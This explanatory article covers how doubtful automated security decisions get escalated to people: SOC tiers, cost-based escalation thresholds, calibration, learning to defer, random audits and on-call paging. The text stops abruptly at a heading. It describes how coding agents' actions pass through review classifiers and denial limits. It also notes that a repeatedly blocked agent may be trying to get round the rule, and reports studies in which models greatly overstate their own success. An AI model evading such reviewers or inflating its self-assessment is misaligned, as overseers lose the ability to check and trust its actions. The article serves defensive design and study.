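# Escalating contested automated security decisions in time

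## What an escalation channel does

An escalation channel is the set of rules, people and tools that carries a doubtful or disputed security decision from the person who first reviews it to someone with more authority, and brings back an answer. Software makes these decisions when it closes an alert, blocks an account, isolates a machine from the network, or allows an AI agent (a program that pursues a task by issuing its own commands) to take an action. Such software is now common in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew on 444 practitioner responses, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Many of the others presumably have no written rule for where to send a doubtful verdict.

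### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an employee's account signs in at 9:10 from a country where she has never worked. The identity software scores the sign-in as risky and raises an alert. A first-tier analyst, the most junior person on the shift, opens it. Microsoft's *How To*, a guide to investigating such alerts in the company's Entra identity service, lists what to compare with the employee's past behaviour: the application, the device, the location, the IP address and her browser's identifying string. If she has recently travelled to that country, or if the address belongs to the company's private network service, the analyst can immediately confirm the sign-in as safe. If she says she never signed in, the analyst can immediately mark it as compromised and reset her password. Microsoft recommends asking her directly, but warns that an attacker may control her email and chat.

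In this example, the analyst cannot tell from the checks whether this is an attack. The device is new, her calendar mentions a trip without naming the place, and she does not pick up the phone. The analyst probably could not do much about an attack anyway. Filar, Seymour and Park (2017) interviewed and observed security teams for the software vendor Endgame, and report in *Ask Me Anything* that first-tier analysts typically have "little to no authority" to act on a suspicious event. The analysts open a case and assign it to a senior colleague.

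The company in the example gives that colleague thirty minutes. The session stays open during that time, and the account locks automatically if nobody answers. The senior analyst looks beyond the alert and sees that the session has begun to download a large volume of files, which Microsoft calls a strong indication of compromise. She suspends the account and ends its open sessions. If the employee had called back from her hotel before any download began, the analyst would have confirmed the sign-in as safe and released the account. Confirming a compromise raises the user's risk level to high, while confirming safety clears it and makes the software relearn what is normal for her. A risk history shows these changes for 90 days.

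### The six parts

Every such channel has six parts. The trigger is the condition that escalates a case, in this example the analyst's failure to classify the alert. The path is the route from one desk to the next. The person with authority is whoever may settle the case, who isn't necessarily the person who understands it best. The time limit is how long the case may wait. The default action is what the system does during the wait and if no answer comes. The record documents the case for the next person who handles it and for anyone who later asks why the account was locked.

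The same parts appear in two newer settings: the approval of an AI agent's actions, and the review of accounts that an AI company's software has flagged for misuse. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the approval procedure in Codex, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* covers what a banned user can do.

| Part | Login alert in the example | Action by a Codex agent | Banned Anthropic account |
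|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The analyst cannot classify the alert | The agent asks to leave its sandbox, the restricted area in which it may work freely | The user appeals |
| Path | First-tier analyst to senior analyst | Agent to a separate reviewer, then to the user | Appeal form to the Safeguards team |
| Authority | Senior analyst | Reviewer, user and written policy, in rising order | Safeguards team |
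| Time limit | Thirty minutes | A timeout on the review | A reply "as soon as we can" |
| Default action | Session stays open, then the account locks | The action does not run | The ban stands, though many users can still export their data |
| Record | Case file and risk history | Session transcripts and a list of recent denials | Published totals of bans and appeals |

SOCs usually arrange the escalation path in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which Tier 1 does the initial sorting, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers and carries out forensic work. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues) covers a commercial European SOC whose Tier 1 consists of student interns with two weeks of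 training. The interns either dismiss each alert or pass it to Tier 2 with the evidence they have gathered. They have little power to act themselves, but they largely determine which alerts senior analysts see. A dismissed alert goes no further, so an attack that an intern dismisses by mistake may go unnoticed for a long time.

The record is also less complete in practice than an escalation chart implies. Kersten and colleagues had five interns think aloud through 400 investigations, and found that the interns often relied on assumptions about an alert without looking at all the relevant evidence. A senior analyst who receives such a case has to rebuild part of it. Record-keeping also takes time. In Filar and colleagues' breakdown of a shift, analysts spend half their time sorting alerts and the other half creating cases, writing reports and briefing the next shift.

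The first reviewer of an AI agent's request can be another AI agent. When an agent in OpenAI's Codex requests access to a blocked network address, for example, a second agent reviews the request. It sees a shortened transcript and the exact action proposed, but not the first agent's private reasoning, and returns a verdict with a rationale. After a denial, the first agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

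Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar arrangement with a different outcome. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions by hand. Both companies treat repeated refusals as a trigger in their own right. This is sensible, because an agent that keeps getting blocked is either confused about its task or trying to get round the rule, and a person ought to look in both cases.

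Account review has a longer escalation path. *Our commitment to community safety*, from OpenAI, says trained staff assess flagged accounts in context because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. A small share of higher-risk cases goes to a further stage with more expertise, and the company notifies the police where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The authority to act begins at a lower level than in a SOC. The small team that reviews chats about harming other people may itself ban accounts, according to an OpenAI statement in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

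### Uncertainty and dispute

In the login example, the analyst did not know whether the employee had signed in, but there was no disagreement. He could have found out from a phone call or a travel booking. Anyone who has the missing fact can resolve this kind of uncertainty, whatever their rank.

Suppose the employee does call back. She insists the login was hers and wants her account restored, but the analyst has seen the downloads and doesn't believe her. More evidence might settle the disagreement. If it doesn't, they have a dispute, which needs someone with the authority to overrule one of them. A channel staffed with excellent investigators can still stall on a dispute if none of them has that authority, because they can only offer another opinion.

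In Codex, a user who thinks the reviewer wrongly denied an action can pick it from a list and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The retry still passes through the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the written policy doesn't let users authorize that class of action. An employer's policy takes precedence over the user's settings, so the order of authority is clear before a dispute starts. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, but a user can still carry them out by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

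For banned accounts, it is less clear that an appeal reaches a higher authority. Appeals go to Anthropic's Safeguards team, which also designs the detection software that leads to bans. A different team member may well hear the appeal, but it stays within the group whose work it challenges. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (January 2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2024, about 4% succeeded (1,500 of 36,000), according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The rates could be this low because nearly all bans were right or because the people hearing appeals tended to defer to the original decision. They also cover only users who appealed.

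The number of bans has since grown about eightfold, to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 by Anthropic's count, or roughly 63,000 a day. No review team could read that many accounts closely, so for most of these users an appeal is probably the first time a person considers the case. OpenAI also offers appeals, and states in its *UK Online Safety Act* that it aims to review them promptly, with more time for complex cases. Neither "promptly" nor "as soon as we can" gives the user a specific deadline.

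### Why most alerts are false alarms

A detector can make two kinds of mistake: false positives, which are alarms about harmless events, and false negatives, which are attacks that raise no alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that do not. An analyst most wants to know how likely it is that the alarm in front of her is real. To work that out, she also needs the base rate, which is the share of all events that are attacks.

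Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the consequence with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for the sick and for the healthy alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and the test finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Someone with a positive result therefore has a chance of about 1% of being ill. In symbols, with I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives:

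P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I)]

When P(I) is tiny, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first unless the false positive rate is tiny too. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. The detection rate matters far less than the false positive rate. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, with the false positive rate held at 1 in 100,000, only reduces the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58%.

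His installation was hypothetical, but later measurements point the same way. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed alerts at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Of 14.4 million network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, 1,114 belonged to successful attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite this study when they report that about 0.01% of daily alerts in a working SOC were linked to a real attack.

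Most of the other 99.99% were not errors. Some 27% came from real attackers who failed. Another 49% were what researchers call benign triggers, where the alert correctly matched a rule but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the behaviour, such as leaving an obsolete encryption key on a machine about to retire. Yang and colleagues could not explain the remaining 24%, which may include attacks that nobody noticed. The 21 practitioners whom Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed for *99% False Positives* gave a similar account, attributing most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers. These triggers matter for escalation because, even when a key is known to be obsolete, someone with authority over the machine has to decide whether the organisation will tolerate it.

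The 0.01% is a share of the alerts that a first detector has already raised, so it is the base rate for whatever filter comes next, including an AI tool that decides which alerts a person should see. Suppose such a tool correctly sorted 99% of the Illinois alerts from successful attacks and 99% of the rest. It would pass on about 1,100 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, along with some 144,000 others. Analysts would receive around 250 alerts a day instead of 25,000, but fewer than one in a hundred would come from a successful attack. Those alerts would also be concentrated in time. A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts within a few hours, apparently nearly all of the 1,114. On most days, then, none of the alerts that reached a person would have come from a successful attack, and reviewing them would delay the response to one that did.

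The data cover only network alerts from one SOC, the Illinois centre, which has nine staff and an unusually open network. The exact percentage will therefore not apply to a bank or a hospital, but the arithmetic holds wherever attacks are rare.

A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Yang and colleagues found that 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no network alert. The November 2021 break-in raised alerts only after the attacker was inside, when the compromised server began scanning other machines at 3:44 a.m. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11.

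## When a decision should be passed up

Comparing the costs of different mistakes also settles when software should decide a case alone, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn the comparison into a rule. Let p be the probability that the software's decision is right, E the cost of an error, and R the cost of a review by a person. Software that acts alone is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. Escalating costs R every time. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

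(1 − p) × E > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R ÷ E.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 50 units and a review as a loss of 1. The software should then escalate any decision that is less than 98% likely to be right (1 − 1/50). At 97%, acting without a review has an expected loss of 1.5 units, which is more than the loss from a review, so the software should escalate. At 99%, the expected loss is only 0.5 units, so it should act on its own.

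*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to C.-K. Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. Since E depends on the action, the same software may need several thresholds. If locking out a genuine employee costs as much as five reviews, 80% confidence is enough to lock an account, while closing an alert about a possible intruder may require 98% or more.

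E is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. It should be the extra harm that follows from one wrong decision, and few organisations have an estimate of that. The cost of a whole breach is usually too high, because one break-in can set off many alerts, and wrongly closing one of them would rarely cost the organisation the full amount. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach. If E were that high and a review cost $15, an error would cost about 325,000 times as much as a review, and the threshold would be 99.9997%. At the Illinois supercomputing centre's base rate of 0.01%, the expected loss from ignoring an alert would be $488, which would wrongly imply that analysts should read all 25,000 alerts a day.

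### How many reviews the rule creates

The formula does not account for the number of reviewers. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 3% of them fall below the threshold. At 15 minutes each, those 300 reviews would take 75 hours, or seven and a half hours for each of ten analysts. A rate of 3% is not unusually high. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) bases its escalation rates for coding agents on telemetry in which agents escalated between 1% and 3% of the time. Fifteen minutes may also be too short for the most important cases, since 65% of the successful attacks that Yang and colleagues studied took more than one analyst to investigate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a percentage is not an operating policy until someone has calculated how many cases people would have to review.

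The other 9,700 decisions go through without review. Each is at least 98% likely to be right, so up to 194 could be wrong. The rule allows these errors because reviewing all 9,700 decisions would cost 9,700 units and prevent at most 194 errors worth 50 units each, also 9,700 units in total. An organisation that finds 194 errors a day intolerable has probably set E too low, or needs a cheaper form of review. Halving the cost of a review would move the threshold to 99%.

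### Whether 98% means 98%

All of this assumes that the software is calibrated, meaning that 98% of the decisions to which it assigns 98% confidence are right. An organisation can check this by grouping past decisions by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of decisions in each group that were right. Calibration matters most near the threshold because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system with a threshold of 80% does the same thing whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

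DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias moves the threshold by the same amount. If the software overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points, a nominal threshold of 98% works as a threshold of 93%. A decision with a 94% chance of being right then goes unreviewed. The expected cost of skipping the review is three units, whereas the review would have cost one.

They also tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films, with moral dilemmas as a side test. Each model saw a case, usually with a hint about how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that type. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The hinted accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to above 100%, so some models would have escalated most cases even with a perfect hint. Neither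 model size nor model family predicted this threshold.

Without the hint, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages hid some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini's choices implied an overall accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%, but they understated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overstated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

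Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. When the prompt said that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct escalation decisions rose only from 62% to 64%, though it reached 79% when the model could also reason at length. Training the model on worked cost calculations raised the share to almost 100%. Without the hint, the trained model invented an accuracy figure and calculated correctly from it, but its score at that cost ratio fell to between 48% and 68%. A model can evidently learn the rule without learning how reliable its own answers are. None of the tasks concerned security, and all were choices between two options.

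AI agents that carry out long tasks have done worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models from late 2025 a hundred programming tasks and had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate whether each finished solution was correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the true success rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so a threshold of 98% would probably have escalated few of its tasks. More recently, *Blind Spots* (2026) reported overconfidence of 13 to 41 percentage points in every model it tested on command-line tasks.

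An organisation can correct a model's confidence scores afterwards by fitting an adjustment to past cases with known outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the average gap between stated and actual success fell to about one point. But the adjustment cannot improve how the scores rank the cases. When one solution had succeeded and another had failed, the model's unadjusted score was higher for the successful one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A system that gives every task a 35% chance of success, and succeeds at 35% of them, is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones a person should see. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), however, concludes that agents' scores are useful for ranking cases but need correction before anyone reads them as probabilities.

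A threshold for individual actions should use the probability that each action will do harm, rather than the probability that the agent will finish its task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence as the chance that the whole task will eventually succeed, because many different steps can lead to a good result. That definition suits a programming benchmark, but it is inadequate for security because an agent can complete its task and expose a password on the way.

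### Software that declines to decide

Researchers call a system that may abstain a selective classifier, or a classifier with a reject option. As it passes up more cases, its error rate on the rest should fall. The error-reject curve plots this error rate against the share of cases passed up, showing how much each extra review improves accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective prediction to deep neural networks in 2017. In the same year, Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated, which makes any threshold based on their raw scores less reliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also build on Guo and colleagues' work.

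Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the case resembles both harmless and malicious examples. In novelty rejection, it resembles nothing in the training data. A confidence threshold is designed for ambiguity and can fail badly on novelty, because a classifier may assign an extreme score to something unlike its training data. Canale (2026) gives an example in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. A neural network had separated malicious from harmless Windows programs almost perfectly. It was then given harmless programs built with a family of tools absent from its training data, and it rated 18% of them above 0.999 on its scale of maliciousness, so no sensible threshold would have marked those verdicts as doubtful.

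Abstaining is only worthwhile if the person who receives the case does better. Madras and colleagues made this objection in 2018, as *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for fraud detection, recounts, and proposed learning to defer. In this method the system learns from the record of human decisions as well as from the correct answers. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes the aim as minimising a single total, made up of the machine's losses on the cases it keeps and the human's losses on the cases it hands over. The cost rule changes accordingly. If reviewers get a share q of such cases wrong, escalation pays when

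(1 − p) × E > R + q × E, which is the same as p < 1 − R ÷ E − q.

If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time and the costs are the same as before, the threshold falls from 98% to 93%. The threshold should also differ between types of case. An analyst may recognise a colleague's odd but legitimate script at a glance, yet be no better than the software at judging a disguised program. Low confidence is then a poor reason to send the disguised program to that analyst, though someone more specialised might help.

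Mozannar and Sontag followed in 2020 with a training method designed to approach the best division of labour between model and human as the data grow. But suitable data are hard to get. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that learning to defer needs a human verdict on every training case, while fraud analysts normally see only the hardest ones. To train such a system, a SOC would need its analysts to judge thousands of routine alerts, which is the work it hoped to spare them. Once the system is running, the cases it decides itself get no human verdict either, so later versions have less to learn from.

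Later work has relaxed these assumptions one at a time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) is one of a series of methods that add a deferral rule to an existing model without retraining it. Lykouris and Weng (2025) had a classifier learn while choosing which cases to admit to human review. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) object that most earlier methods treat a reviewer's reliability as fixed, and they estimate it from the reviewer's recent results instead. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) learn the threshold from reviews as they come in and let it vary with the backlog.

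Little of this has reached security operations. Ndichu and colleagues had to make an exception to include one 2025 preprint that applies learning-to-defer methods to alerts, because they otherwise required peer review or at least ten citations.

### A 2026 study of security alerts

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested how the way confidence scores are handled affects which alerts are escalated. They used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled network traffic, and treated each record as an alert to escalate or close. Two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, estimated the probability that each record was an attack. The penalty was 10 units for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm.

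The paper sets the escalation threshold at an attack probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. This assumes that missing an attack costs 10 units, reviewing a false alarm costs one, and escalating a real attack costs nothing. If every review cost one unit, the threshold would be 10%.

The study compared three policies. The baseline escalated any alert with a raw score of at least 0.5. The "misaligned" policy represented analysts who trust uncorrected scores too much and escalate only at 0.7 or above. The "aligned" policy recalibrated the scores and then applied the 9% threshold.

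| Classifier | Policy | Missed attacks | False alarms escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline (0.5) | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned (0.7) | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned (0.09) | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline (0.5) | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned (0.7) | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
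| Random forest | Aligned (0.09) | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned policy cut the total cost relative to the baseline by about sixfold for the logistic regression and fifteenfold for the random forest. These are large reductions, but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that Chowdhury and Tanvir claim, and false alarms rose by half or more. The misaligned policy was harmful with only one of the classifiers. With the random forest, moving from 0.5 to 0.7 added 109 missed attacks but removed more than 4,000 false alarms, so the total cost fell slightly.

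The design cannot show how much of the gain came from calibration, because the aligned policy changed the scores and the threshold together. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% would probably catch many more attacks by itself. The policy also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a corrected probability between 45% and 55%, but this rule has no effect because the 9% threshold already escalates those alerts.

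No analyst took part in the study. The 0.7 threshold is an assumption about how people behave, and a trial with 40 participants is planned but has not been run. Attacks are also far more common in the test data, which contain at least 32,490 of them, than among the Illinois centre's alerts. The study does support the narrower but useful conclusion that 0.5 is a poor default threshold when a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

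### Fixed rules

A score threshold is easy to adjust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a guard that gives each action an AI agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100, allows actions that score below a set value and sends the rest to a person. Raising or lowering that value changes the reviewers' workload at once. But the threshold works only if the score is reliable, and for some actions no score is reliable enough. If wrongly deleting a backup is 100,000 times as bad as having a person review the deletion, the deletion must be at least 99.999% likely to be correct before the software acts alone. Verifying that figure would take hundreds of thousands of past deletions with known outcomes.

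A fixed rule avoids the problem by naming actions that a person must always approve, such as deleting a backup, however confident the software is. This is the cost rule with E so large that no achievable confidence is enough. Claude Code's ban on automatically approving the sending of secrets to an outside destination works this way. Anyone can check whether the software followed such a rule, but checking a probability is much harder.

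The same reasoning applies to rare, severe alerts. Canale built a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with a language model that could close alerts. When the model filtered alerts alone, it closed 31–44% of the attacks it was shown. In the recommended design, severe signals of a rare type and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. Over three simulated runs, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded, and the model closed none of the 25 left to it. In three new runs, it closed four. The rule evidently limited the damage but did not make the model's own judgement safe.

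Rules of this kind have to be narrow. Canale matched single events against 29 known bad patterns and caught 73% of the attacks, but it also produced 4,640 false positives a day, which would take 1,160 hours to review at 15 minutes each. But narrow rules have gaps. An attacker who learns that every download above ten gigabytes goes to a person can avoid review by downloading nine.

### Disagreement as a trigger

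Another approach is to have two models or two analysts judge the same case separately, and to escalate it if they disagree. A cheaper version is to ask one model the same question several times and count how many answers match. Saketos and colleagues use this count as one of their confidence signals. Neither version requires anyone to state a probability. But the method works only if the judges make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

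*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems and all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Agreement was even weaker evidence of correctness in Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks. Before any work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in a finished solution, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

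*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates both the weakness and a way around it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so some model dissented in about nine tenths of the cases where the majority was wrong. A vote discards that dissent, but an escalation channel could send the question to a person. This would require many reviews, because with 15 models at least one also dissents on many questions that the majority gets right.

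With human judges, a second opinion doubles the work on every case. It can also produce disagreements that more evidence won't settle, since judges differ about how much risk is acceptable.

### Errors that nobody escalates

If the software makes an error with high confidence, no fixed rule applies and no other model disagrees, the software never escalates the decision. Sometimes the affected person reports the error, as when an employee whose account is wrongly locked phones the help desk. But an intruder has no reason to report an alert that the software wrongly closed. Mistaken closures are therefore more likely than mistaken blocks to stay hidden, and they usually do more damage.

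*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a workflow in which a cheap screening model decides what a more expensive one should review. It gives the share of all decisions that are wrong and missed by the screening as π × (1 − r), where π is the share of all decisions that are wrong and r is the share of wrong decisions that the screening catches. If 2% of 10,000 daily decisions are wrong and the screening catches 70% of those, it misses 60 errors a day. The escalation channel's records cannot reveal these errors, so reviewers could settle every escalated case correctly and still not know whether the screening had missed 60 errors or 600.

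Saketos and colleagues describe a system that gets feedback on an answer only when it sends the answer to an expert. A few lucky results may make a confidence level look safer than it is. The system then stops escalating cases at that level and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. To prevent this, they use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so that cases at a level with few reviews keep going to experts until enough results accumulate. The method assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant, which a SOC can't rely on because attackers change their techniques.

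The more general solution is to audit closed cases at random. A reviewer re-examines a sample of the decisions that the software settled alone, preferably without seeing its reasoning. Because the sample is random, the software's confidence doesn't affect which cases the reviewer sees.

A clean audit only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 closures and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, this 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. At 15 minutes a case, the audit takes 75 hours, as much as a full day of escalations in the earlier example.

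For closed security alerts, a 1% limit on the error rate is very loose. At the Illinois centre's volume of 25,000 alerts a day, it would allow for 250 wrongly closed attack alerts every day. At the centre's base rate, a tool that closed every alert without any analysis would have an error rate of only 0.01% and would pass a random audit of 300 cases about 97% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 audited cases with no errors, or 7,500 hours, and even that would barely distinguish a good tool from one that closes everything.

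Auditors can get more from the same effort by sampling where errors would do the most harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing human and automated verdicts separately for each risk level and software version. Suppose 250 of the 25,000 daily closures concern administrators' accounts. If auditors checked 300 of these over several days and found no errors, they could estimate that the group contains at most about two or three errors a day. Yang and colleagues found that rare or abnormal patterns of alerts can help isolate real attacks, so unusual closures are also worth sampling.

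A SOC can also plant simulated attacks and count how many the software closes. Every test case is then an attack, so if the software closed none of 300, that would put the miss rate for attacks of that kind below about 1%. The SOC can use planted cases to estimate r, the share of errors that the screening catches, but not π, because the tester chose how many to plant. Planted cases also resemble attacks that somebody has already thought of. In Canale's simulation, the complete system kept 61% of attacks in its main test, but detected only 17% of attacks of types held out from its tuning.

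## Who receives the case and who may decide it

Once a case crosses a threshold, it has to reach someone who can decide it, at any hour. Suppose at 2:10 a.m. security software sees an online shop's payment server sending data to an unfamiliar address. The software could cut the server off within seconds, but this would also stop the shop's sales, so a fixed rule requires a person's approval. The night analyst looks at the traffic and thinks someone is probably stealing card data, but she has no authority to take the shop offline.

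### From the page to the answer

The escalation software uses the type of case and the duty rota to find the manager authorised to stop payments that night. The rule should name a role that someone always fills, because a particular person may be on holiday. The software then pages the manager with an alert designed to interrupt him, such as a phone call or a notification that overrides a silenced phone. An email may go unread until morning, and in a break-in the attacker may see it.

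When the manager presses a key to acknowledge the page, he takes the case and the software stops calling other people, but he hasn't decided anything yet. If he doesn't acknowledge the page within, say, five minutes, the software pages his deputy, and five minutes later the head of operations. If each of the three misses one page in ten, independently of the others, all three miss the same page once in a thousand times. The real figure will be higher because a phone outage or a company party can affect all three at once.

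Paging a whole group chat can fail because each member may assume that another has taken the case. A manager who acknowledges the page and then falls back asleep is a bigger problem than one who never answers, because the software stops calling once someone acknowledges. The channel therefore needs a second timer that starts at the acknowledgement and pages the next person if the manager hasn't decided by the time it runs out.

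The analyst hands over her evidence, the manager approves the isolation, and his answer goes back to her. The answer should include the decision, the reason for it, who will carry it out and when it expires. If the analyst never hears the outcome, she can't carry it out or learn which cases were worth escalating.

### Climbing the tiers or going straight to the manager

In a tiered SOC, the same case might pass through Tier 2 and Tier 3 before reaching the manager. This saves him time, because if each tier settles 80% of the cases it receives, only 4 of every 100 escalations reach him. But each tier adds a wait and may dismiss a real attack. If each recognises 90% of the attacks it sees, only 81% reach the manager.

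A direct line avoids both losses, but it would send the manager all 100 cases, and he would probably stop reading them carefully. The choice should depend on whether the first reviewer lacks knowledge, which the next tier may have, or only authority, which the next tier also lacks. The night analyst lacks some of each, since she is fairly sure of the theft but not certain. For a case this serious, the channel can page the senior analyst and the manager at the same time, so that one examines the traffic while the other weighs the cost of closing the shop.

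### What the handover must contain

Kersten and colleagues studied what junior analysts look at before escalating an alert, in the European SOC that employs student interns as its first tier. Real attacks there were too rare to study, so they replayed traffic from ten attacks into the SOC's sensors. They mixed the resulting 22 attack alerts with 178 alerts from the SOC's own data that needed no escalation. Five interns with about three months' experience investigated 80 alerts each, so two interns examined each alert.

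The researchers then recorded which of four types of information each intern had gathered. The types come from their earlier study, in which following the four in order raised junior analysts' odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. An analyst who had been right half the time would then be right about 73% of the time.

About a year later, four new interns investigated 18 of the same alerts with a support tool. The tool had a tab for each of the four types of information, filled in some details automatically and offered ready-made searches. The table shows the share of attack investigations in which interns gathered each type, out of 44 without the tool and 20 with it.

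| Type of information | Question it answers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the rule behind the alert matter for this customer? | 80% | 100% |
| Related alerts | Has this alert appeared before, and what else appeared around it? | 50% | 100% |
| Context | What was the affected machine doing? | 98% | 95% |
| Attack evidence | Who is attacking, how, and did it work? | 89% | 100% |

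At most half of the handovers from the first group could have covered related alerts, because an intern can't hand over something he never looked up. The SOC also told interns to escalate alerts one at a time, even when several belonged to one attack. An intern in the first group mentioned only once that they recognised an alert as part of an attack they had already investigated. So a senior analyst could receive one attack as several separate cases.

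Interns using the tool took a median of 5.5 steps to investigate an attack, compared with 8 for those without it. The tool saved no steps on harmless alerts, and some interns kept looking for evidence after they had enough to dismiss one. These results come from nine interns at one SOC, and different people worked with and without the tool. The experiments measured how the interns investigated, but not whether senior analysts received better reports. Kersten and colleagues note signs in earlier research of a gap between what second-tier analysts expect in a report and what first-tier analysts write.

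A handover should cover all four types and link to the logs behind them. It should also list the checks that found nothing useful. One intern in the study opened a log, checked an address in it and then realised it was the wrong log, and did this eight times. A note of which logs were wrong would spare the next person the same search.

The manager needs some information that only the analyst has, such as the steps she has already taken to contain the attack and how sure she is. She should separate observations from conclusions, so that he can accept that "the server sent four gigabytes to an address it had never contacted" while doubting that it means theft. She should also ask a question he can answer. "May I take the payment server offline until 6 a.m.?" will get a faster reply than "Please look at this", especially if she includes the deadline and the default action.

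### Authority to advise, to stop and to restart

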